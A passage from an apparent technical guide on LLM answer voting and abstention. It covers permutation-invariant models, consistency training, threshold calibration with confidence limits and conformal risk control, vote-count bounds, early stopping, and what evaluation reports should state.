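*A novel method for analyzing output variations from large language model* (2026) describes a method for permuted answer options that can abstain. It fits a Gaussian mixture, a combination of several bell curves, to the scores that a model gives the options under different orders. It then uses the fitted curves to calculate, for each option, the probability that most orders select it and a separate inconsistency score. The system abstains if the highest inconsistency score reaches a threshold. The method needs the model's score for every option, but the curves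 can be fitted without knowing the right answers, and curves fitted on MMLU can be applied to medical questions.

Measuring how strongly the model prefers each option can distinguish questions that a vote treats as the same. If the model chooses one option in three of four orders, it might prefer another slightly or strongly in the fourth. A rule that requires the same answer in all four orders abstains in both cases.

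That unanimity rule is one of six alternatives in the published comparison program. Of the others, one uses the confidence of a single order, one uses its entropy, one averages the confidence over all orders, and two measure how much the probabilities differ between orders. The tests covered Llama-2, Llama-3 and GLM-4. On medical datasets, the new method consistently outperformed existing methods at abstaining but matched them at choosing the answer. The summary of results doesn't name the two existing abstention methods it mentions, so this result may not apply to the unanimity rule.

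The comparison also has two weaknesses for anyone building a voting system. It reports answered accuracy and an F1 score, which combines missed errors with unnecessary abstentions, but not each rule's coverage. And it counts an abstention as correct if the answer under one particular order was wrong, even when a vote over all the orders would have given the right answer.

### A model that ignores the order

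Another approach is to modify an existing model so that its answer can't depend on the order of the options, as *Set-LLM* does. Language models normally number the words in a prompt from start to finish and let each word draw on the words before it. In the modified model, every option starts from the same position number, and the words of one option can't draw on those of another. The model can still compare the options when it writes its answer, but nothing in its input marks one option as first. The prompt must leave out letters such as A and B, since these would indicate an order.

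The change requires access to the model's weights and some further training. After training on each benchmark, a single run of the modified model beat a majority vote over permuted orders of the ordinary model in 16 of 20 comparisons, which covered five small base models and four benchmarks. The benefit varied between base models. On the science questions of ARC-Challenge, the modified model scored 65.0% against 60.2% for the vote with Gemma 2B, but 75.9% against 76.4% with Llama 3.2 3B.

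If a model gives the same answer for every option order, voting over those orders is useless for abstention. The vote share is always 1, so every wrong answer passes any threshold, including Gemma 2B's wrong answers on 35% of questions. The developer has to use the probability of the chosen answer instead, or vary something else, such as the wording.

### Training a model to agree with itself

Training can also make an ordinary model's answers more consistent without forcing them to be identical. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2026) does this without needing to know the correct answers. It gives a model each question in 4 to 15 differently worded templates and trains it towards the answer that has a strict majority. A second part of the training pulls the model's outputs for variants with minority or less confident answers towards its outputs for variants with confident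 majority answers. The method skips questions where no answer has a strict majority.

On 11 datasets, this raised the average pairwise agreement of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct by 11.6 points and its F1 score by 8.9. Individual results varied widely:

| Model and task | Agreement before | After | F1 before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, choosing the end of a story (StoryCloze) | 85.2 | 97.3 | 85.4 | 96.3 |
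| Qwen2.5-3B, judging whether a statement follows from a text (ANLI R3) | 52.8 | 68.7 | 31.0 | 35.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, comparing word meanings (WiC) | 59.5 | 65.1 | 35.4 | 29.8 |

In the last row, the model became more consistent but less accurate. The training depends on the majority being right, and Hejabi and colleagues found it least reliable on WiC and two other datasets.

In *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) reward a model for correctness as well as agreement. They use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many replies and learns to favour those that earn a higher reward. The model answers each multiple-choice question with the options in each of the four cyclic shifts and in reversed order. A reply gets +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, plus another +1 if it matches the most frequent choice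 across all the orders and −1 if it doesn't. Apart from small adjustments for length and format, the total is therefore 2 for a right reply that matches, −2 for a wrong reply that doesn't, and 0 for a wrong reply that matches or a right reply that doesn't.

They then tested the models under all 24 orders. On GPQA, the graduate-level science questions, the results were:

| Model | Training | Accuracy with one order | Average vote share | Accuracy of the vote |
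|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None added | 27.3% | 40.0% | 27.2% |
| | Reward for right answers only | 29.5% | 55.6% | 29.7% |
| | Permutation-aware | 32.1% | 57.2% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | None added | 32.5% | 48.2% | 30.4% |
| | Reward for right answers only | 40.4% | 63.2% | 43.8% |
| | Permutation-aware | 42.3% | 72.4% | 56.7% |

Most of the increase in agreement came from ordinary training on correct answers, especially for Llama. Voting added 14 points to Qwen3-8B's accuracy after permutation-aware training, although it had lowered accuracy slightly before the training.

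### What agreement is worth after such training

Training for agreement may make agreement a worse sign that an answer is right. This is an inference, since neither Hejabi and colleagues nor Zheng and colleagues tested a threshold on the trained models. Suppose three of five variants give the same wrong answer. A system that requires four matching votes would abstain. Training towards the majority pushes the other two variants to the same wrong answer, so the system would then give that answer even if it required all five votes to match.

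The results from Zheng and colleagues only partly support this. For Llama-3.1-8B on GPQA, the average vote share exceeded the accuracy of the vote by 13 points before permutation-aware training and by 24 points after it, so agreement overstated accuracy by more after training. But the gap shrank in six of the nine cases they tested, which covered three models on three multiple-choice benchmarks.

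These averages don't show whether right answers still have higher vote shares than wrong ones, but for Qwen3-8B on GPQA the published figures limit how much higher the shares can be. After permutation-aware training, 42.3% of all replies were right, and the vote was right on 56.7% of questions. The right winners' average vote share was therefore at most 42.3/56.7, or 75%. Winning answers, right and wrong, received 72.4% of all votes. At least 72.4 − 42.3 = 30.1 points of that must have gone to wrong winners on the other 43.3% of questions, so their average share was at least 70%. A threshold on vote share could hardly separate right winners from wrong ones when the right winners' average is at most five points higher. The figures for the untrained model give no comparable limit, so they can't show whether the training caused the small gap.

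A developer who adopts a model trained this way should therefore measure its answered accuracy again at every threshold. New wordings may not restore the lost disagreement, because agreement also rose on templates that Hejabi and colleagues had left out of the training.

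## Choosing the threshold and the number of prompts

To choose a threshold, a developer needs a calibration set of questions that have known answers and resemble those the system will get in use. The system runs every variant of every question, and the developer counts how many questions it would answer at each threshold and how many of those answers would be wrong. The developer then picks the lowest threshold that meets a maximum error rate, or the highest that meets a minimum coverage, and needs to test it on fresh questions.

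### Small calibration sets

Suppose the 100 invented questions are the calibration set, and at most 20% of the answers given may be wrong.

| Threshold (votes of 5) | Answered | Wrong | Observed error rate | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 26 | 26% | 34.2% |
| 3 | 84 | 16 | 19% | 27.5% |
| 4 | 68 | 9 | 13% | 22.0% |
| 5 | 50 | 4 | 8% | 17.4% |

The last column is the Clopper–Pearson limit, the true error rate at which this few errors would occur only 5% of the time. A threshold of three votes meets the target by the observed error rate, but a developer who wants to be 95% confident has to require all five, which cuts coverage from 84% to 50%. With 1,000 questions in the same proportions, the limit at four votes would be about 16%, so requiring four would be enough.

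If the system has answered few questions, getting them all right is only weak evidence that its error rate is low. When n answers contain no errors, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is the value of e that solves (1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05. For 50 unanimous answers, all correct, the limit is 5.8%. Ruling out an error rate above 5% at this confidence level takes 59 error-free answers, and ruling out one above 1% takes 299.

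Salem and colleagues show how the number of labelled questions affects coverage. They set thresholds on Llama-3.1-8B's probability for its chosen option (not on votes), with a 10% limit on errors among answered science questions. With 25 labelled questions, they could not certify any threshold. With 50, the system answered 28% of questions, with 100 it answered 56%, and with 500 it answered 70%.

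Their limit should have failed in at most 5% of trials, but the error rate exceeded 10% in 9–11% of them. They tried up to 100 thresholds and kept the most permissive one that passed, so a bad threshold had many chances to pass by luck. This is a likelier cause than the small calibration sets they blame, because small sets make the limit loose, and a loose limit should fail less often. Random variation in the test questions probably caused some failures too. Learn then Test, a method described in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026), corrects for trying many thresholds. With only a few vote levels, a simple version is to start at the strictest threshold and lower it one vote at a time until one fails. In the table, a threshold of five votes passes and a threshold of four fails, so the developer keeps five.

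### Choosing on the test set

The same kind of luck inflates results when a developer picks the best system on the test set. Suppose a developer tries 20 combinations of prompt variants and thresholds, each of which answers 50 questions and has a true accuracy of 85%. Each combination has an 11% chance of scoring 92% or better. If the 20 results are independent, there is a 91% chance that at least one of them does so. Real combinations share questions, so the effect is smaller, but the best score is still likely to be too high.

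Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026), in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, measured this effect when choosing among models. They trained five copies of a model, differing only in random seed, and gave each copy 16 tries at each of 240 geometry problems. Compared with the best single copy, choosing the best copy for each problem seemed to add 11.3 percentage points to the share of problems with a success rate of at least 10%. When they chose the copies using half of the tries and scored them on the other half, the gain fell to 2.0 points. A threshold also needs to be chosen and scored on separate data.

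Calibration seems to work well when the calibration and test questions are alike. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) used it to decide when a model should replace a doubtful claim with a vaguer one. Across 500 runs per dataset, the average error rate stayed close to the target.

### Conformal risk control

Gu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026), in *Pause and Reflect*, set the threshold with conformal risk control, which has a simple counting rule but limits a different quantity. They sample 16 lines of reasoning from one prompt, so this is resampling, and weight each answer by a quality score. The winner's share of the total weight replaces the vote share, and the system answers if that share is above the threshold. The rule has three steps:

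1. Choose α, the largest acceptable probability that the system answers a question and gets it wrong.
2. For each threshold, count k, the number of the n calibration questions that the system answers wrongly. An abstention is not an error.
3. Pick the lowest threshold for which k/n ≤ α − (1 − α)/n.

The last condition is the same as (k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α, which amounts to adding one more question and counting it as an error. In the example with 100 questions, an α of 10% allows nine errors and leads to a threshold of four votes, while an α of 5% allows four errors and requires all five votes. If α is below 1/101, the system always abstains, even if it made no errors on the 100 questions.

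The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the calibration questions and the new question were equally likely to come in any order. If the threshold were set using all n + 1 questions, so that the system answered at most a fraction α of them wrongly, the new question would be no more likely than the others to be one of the errors. The probability of an error on it would therefore be at most α. The rule above always gives a threshold at least as strict as this one. A stricter threshold can add abstentions but not wrong answers, so the probability of an error is still at most α.

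This limit applies to the error rate averaged over all questions, including those on which the system abstains, and over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn, so an unlucky calibration set can give a threshold whose error rate exceeds the limit. When coverage is low, the limit also allows a large share of the answers given to be wrong. If a system answers half of the questions and gets 10% of all questions wrong, one in five of its answers is wrong.

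The proof doesn't carry over to the error rate among answered questions, because that rate can rise with the threshold, as it does when the model makes many consistent errors on a test. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) deals with this by measuring how sensitive the chosen threshold is to changes in the calibration set. Another method, COIN, uses upper confidence limits, according to *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026).

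Any method has to abstain on some questions if the plain vote makes more errors than the target allows. If the vote is wrong with probability μ and at most a fraction α of the answers given may be wrong, the system must abstain on at least

(μ − α)/(1 − α)

of the questions, a result that *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) credits to Kotte. With μ = 26% and α = 10%, this is 18%, but only if every withheld answer is wrong. In the invented example, the vote share separates right from wrong much less well, and the only threshold with an observed error rate below 10% abstains on 50%.

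Gu and colleagues tested their rule on four open models and four benchmarks with 200 calibration questions each, and the measured error rates were close to the targets. On GSM8K, they report that the rule abstained on less than 5% of problems and reached 90.1% accuracy on the problems it answered, compared with 82% for a plain majority vote. Abstention can't explain all of this gain. Even if every withheld answer had been wrong, accuracy would have risen only to 82/95, or 86.3%, so at least 3.8 points must come from the weights.

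### When the questions or prompts change

Exchangeability fails when users ask harder questions than those in the calibration set. Salem and colleagues chose a single threshold on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then tested it on a set in which half were hard. The error rate among answered questions exceeded the 10% limit in 47% of trials for Qwen3-4B and 32% for Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen3-4B's average error rate was 9.9%, so many of its violations were probably small. Salem and colleagues had sorted the questions by difficulty using the same score as the threshold, which could have caused the problem by itself. But when they used another model's scores to sort the questions, violations still occurred in 31–39% of trials across the three models tested.

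A separate threshold for each difficulty group ended the violations for these two models. To be confident about all groups at once, the developer also has to divide the permitted 5% chance of failure among them. With five groups, each gets 1% and needs 44 error-free answers to certify a 10% limit, compared with 29 if there were only one group. With these corrections and fallback thresholds for broader groups, coverage fell from 85% to 48% for Qwen3-4B and from 70% to 48% for Llama-3.1-8B.

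Changing the prompt can also invalidate a threshold. When Salem and colleagues switched Qwen3-4B to a template that asked for reasoning, the old threshold gave an error rate of 20.3%, twice the limit. A new threshold lowered the error rate to 6.7%, but coverage fell to 36%. More formal wording did no harm. A developer who changes the variants, model or temperature of a voting system should recalibrate the threshold.

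Wrong labels in the calibration set mostly reduce coverage. Randomly changing 5% of the labels lowered Qwen3-4B's coverage from 85% to 57%, and changing 10% lowered it to 9%. A wrong label makes a confident, correct answer look like an error, and even a strict threshold may not exclude it.

### How many votes the threshold needs

With five votes, the vote share can only be a multiple of 0.2, so thresholds of 0.65 and 0.8 both require four matching votes. With three or four votes, a threshold of 0.8 requires a unanimous vote. More votes allow finer control over coverage, but each one requires another call.

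Even numbers of votes can also split equally between two answers. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) shows that with two possible answers and random tie-breaking, an even number of independent votes is exactly as accurate as the odd number below it. For example, a fourth vote matters only when it turns a 2–1 lead into a tie. This happens equally often to right and wrong leads, and random tie-breaking reverses half of each, so the gains and losses cancel. On four-option questions, dropping one of the four cyclic shifts to avoid ties would distribute the options unevenly across the slots. It is better to keep all four and either abstain on ties or break them with the average probabilities. A fourth vote also helps a system that abstains, because a 4–0 result is stronger evidence than 3–0.

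Mehta gives a bound on how noisy the vote share is for repeated agent runs. Let s be the probability of the model's most likely answer. According to the bound, which uses Hoeffding's inequality, the observed vote share over n independent runs is within

√(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

of s with probability at least 1 − δ. The table uses δ = 0.05:

| Runs | Votes needed for a share of 0.8 | Margin from Mehta's bound | Corrected margin for four possible answers |
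|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | ±0.78 | ±0.88 |
| 10 | 8 | ±0.43 | ±0.48 |
| 20 | 16 | ±0.30 | ±0.34 |

Eight matching answers out of ten are compatible with a true probability as low as 0.37 by Mehta's bound. The bound covers the worst case, and the error is usually smaller. Mehta notes that the bound is useless with three runs.

The last column is needed because Mehta's proof has a gap. It applies Hoeffding's inequality to one fixed answer, the one that is truly most likely, but the vote share belongs to whichever answer got the most votes, and a wrong answer can win by chance. If a model picks at random among four options, each has a probability of 0.25, but the winning option's share of five votes averages 0.50. The corrected margin allows for any of the K possible answers getting an unusually high count, which replaces ln(2/δ) with ln((K + 1)/δ). Free-text answers may have no small K, in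 which case a developer can identify the top answer from one set of runs and estimate its probability from another.

A calibrated threshold remains valid when vote shares are noisy, provided the system takes the same number of votes per question after deployment as during calibration. The noise makes right answers harder to separate from wrong ones, which lowers coverage or accuracy, but the calibration results already include that loss.

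The bound also assumes that the runs are independent draws, and runs over a fixed set of permutations are not. If a model's replies are deterministic and the system always uses the same four cyclic shifts, a question that splits the vote 3–1 will do so every time. The vote share then has no sampling error, but the four shifts are not a random sample of all 24 orders, so an answer that is stable under them can still change under others. A developer who draws orders at random can apply the bound to the full set of orders, but not to new wordings.

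### What two calls reveal about a third

Liu also shows how to judge the value of more votes from only two calls per labelled question. Let μ be the accuracy of one call and ν the fraction of questions on which both calls are right. If there are two possible answers and the calls on a question are independent, the accuracy of a three-vote majority lies between

ν + 2(μ − ν)² / (1 − μ) and 3ν − 2ν² / μ

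Here are two invented systems with the same single-call accuracy:

| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both calls right | 70% | 76% |
| One call right | 22% | 10% |
| Both calls wrong | 8% | 14% |
| Accuracy of one call | 81% | 81% |
| Accuracy of three votes | 82.7–89.0% | 78.6–85.4% |

Voting certainly helps System 1 but might hurt System 2. If one call is right more than half of the time, voting is guaranteed to help when questions with exactly one right call out of two are more than twice as common as questions with none. The gain from three votes can't exceed half of the rate at which two calls disagree, so voting can't help much if the two calls almost always agree.

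Liu tested this on yes-or-no questions about pairs of texts. Qwen2.5-7B at a temperature of 0.2 gave different answers in two calls on about 0.6% of questions, so a third vote could add at most 0.46 points after allowing for sampling error. For Phi-4-mini at a temperature of 2, with new wording for every call, the results of two calls guaranteed a gain of at least 0.72 points, and three votes actually gained 4.65. Because that experiment both changed the wording and used a very high temperature, it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the wording.

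With more than two options, the lower limit still holds because the right answer wins whenever it has a majority, but the upper limit fails because the right answer can also win without a majority. Drawing a new random order for each call fits the assumption of independence, but using two fixed orders does not. The method also doesn't show how extra votes affect abstention. In one test by Gu and colleagues, coverage kept rising as the number of votes went from 4 to 20, even after accuracy on the answered questions had levelled off.

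### Stopping early

A system that sends its requests one at a time can stop once the remaining votes can't change the winner. This happens when the leader is ahead of every rival by at least the number of votes left, or by more than that number if the rival could win a tie. *EMS* (2026) uses such a rule for votes among several agents. Li and Li replayed stored votes with a limit of 16 resampled calls and found that stopping early saved 28.35% of calls on MMLU-Pro and 30.26% on school mathematics problems, without changing any result. The rule doesn't require independent votes, so it also works for permuted prompts.

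Stopping early, once the remaining votes can't change the result, saves at most half of the calls. With a budget of 16, for example, even if the first seven answers agree, the other nine could still outvote them. For large budgets of independent calls, Li and Li show that the saved fraction approaches m/(1 + m), where m is the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely answers, so a gap of 0.5 saves about a third of the calls. Sending all the requests at once is faster but uses the full budget.

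A threshold changes the rule, because the winner can be certain before the vote share is. After three matching votes out of five, the final result could be anything from 3–2 to 5–0. If the system needs k of n votes and k is more than half of n, it can stop in two cases:

- It answers as soon as one option has k votes.
- It abstains as soon as the leader's votes plus the remaining votes add up to less than k.

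If k is half of n or less, reaching k votes isn't enough to answer, because another option could still overtake the leader. The leader's margin must then also satisfy the first rule. The table shows how many calls each rule needs for some sequences of five replies, where the letters stand for options after mapping:

| Replies | Winner only | Four of five | Five of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| A A A A A | 3 | 4 | 5 |
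| A A B A A | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| A B A C D | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| A B C A A | 5 | 3 | 2 |

With early stopping, a strict threshold takes more calls when the model is consistent and fewer when it isn't. For the 100 invented questions, with each question's votes in random order, the system would make about 4.1 calls per question with a threshold of four votes and 3.8 with a threshold of five. The developer still needs all five votes during calibration to compare several thresholds. Stopping early after that doesn't affect the calibration, because every decision stays the same.

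Looser stopping rules save more calls but can change the result. In a test by Li and Li, they changed between 1 and 22 of 1,200 answers. One such rule, ESC, stops once several answers in a row agree, and *BARS* (2026) tests it with runs of two to four. If a model guesses at random between two answers, its first three replies agree a quarter of the time. A system that treated those three replies as a unanimous vote would answer many questions on which a full vote would have split. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) describes a similar problem in a medical system whose models stop debating once they agree. Final agreement is then 100% on every question that reached a consensus, so it can't separate right answers from wrong ones. The paper instead uses first-round agreement and how votes shifted between rounds.

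### What a report should state

Suppose the 100 invented questions are a fresh test set and the developer has already fixed a threshold of four votes. A report could then include these entries:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Variants | Five random orders of the options, same wording, temperature 0 |
| Parser | Maps each letter back to its option and counts unreadable replies as no vote |
| Tie rule | Abstain |
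| Threshold | Four of five votes, chosen on 500 other questions for at most 15% errors among answers |
| Coverage | 68% (95% interval 58–76%) |
| Answered accuracy | 87% (77–93%) |
| Overall accuracy | 59% (49–68%) |
| Single-prompt accuracy | 68%, averaged over the five variants |
| Baseline at equal cost | A vote over five resampled answers to one prompt, at the same coverage |

The intervals use 100 questions as the sample size, not 500 replies, because replies to the same question are not independent evidence about accuracy on new questions.

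The parser needs a full description because it can affect both the vote share and the measured accuracy. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* examines this in systems that write database queries, where the program that runs the queries and compares their results can also group matching answers for the vote and mark them right or wrong. If its test for a match is too loose, it can merge different answers and accept wrong ones, making the system look more consistent and more accurate than it is.

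A fair comparison of two systems requires equal coverage, so reporting each system's coverage isn't enough. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy and one that answers 80% with 90% accuracy. The first looks more reliable, but the second might also reach 99% on its most confident 5%. Vote thresholds can't always give exactly equal coverage. To reach 60% coverage in the invented example, the system could answer all 50 unanimous questions and a random 10 of the 18 with four votes. On average, about 89% of those answers would be right.

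The last row of the table shows whether permuting the prompt was worthwhile, because five resampled answers cost as much as five permuted prompts and differ only in what makes the answers disagree. If the model reports probabilities, the developer should also test a threshold on the probability from a single call. For Jev, this did about as well as the vote.
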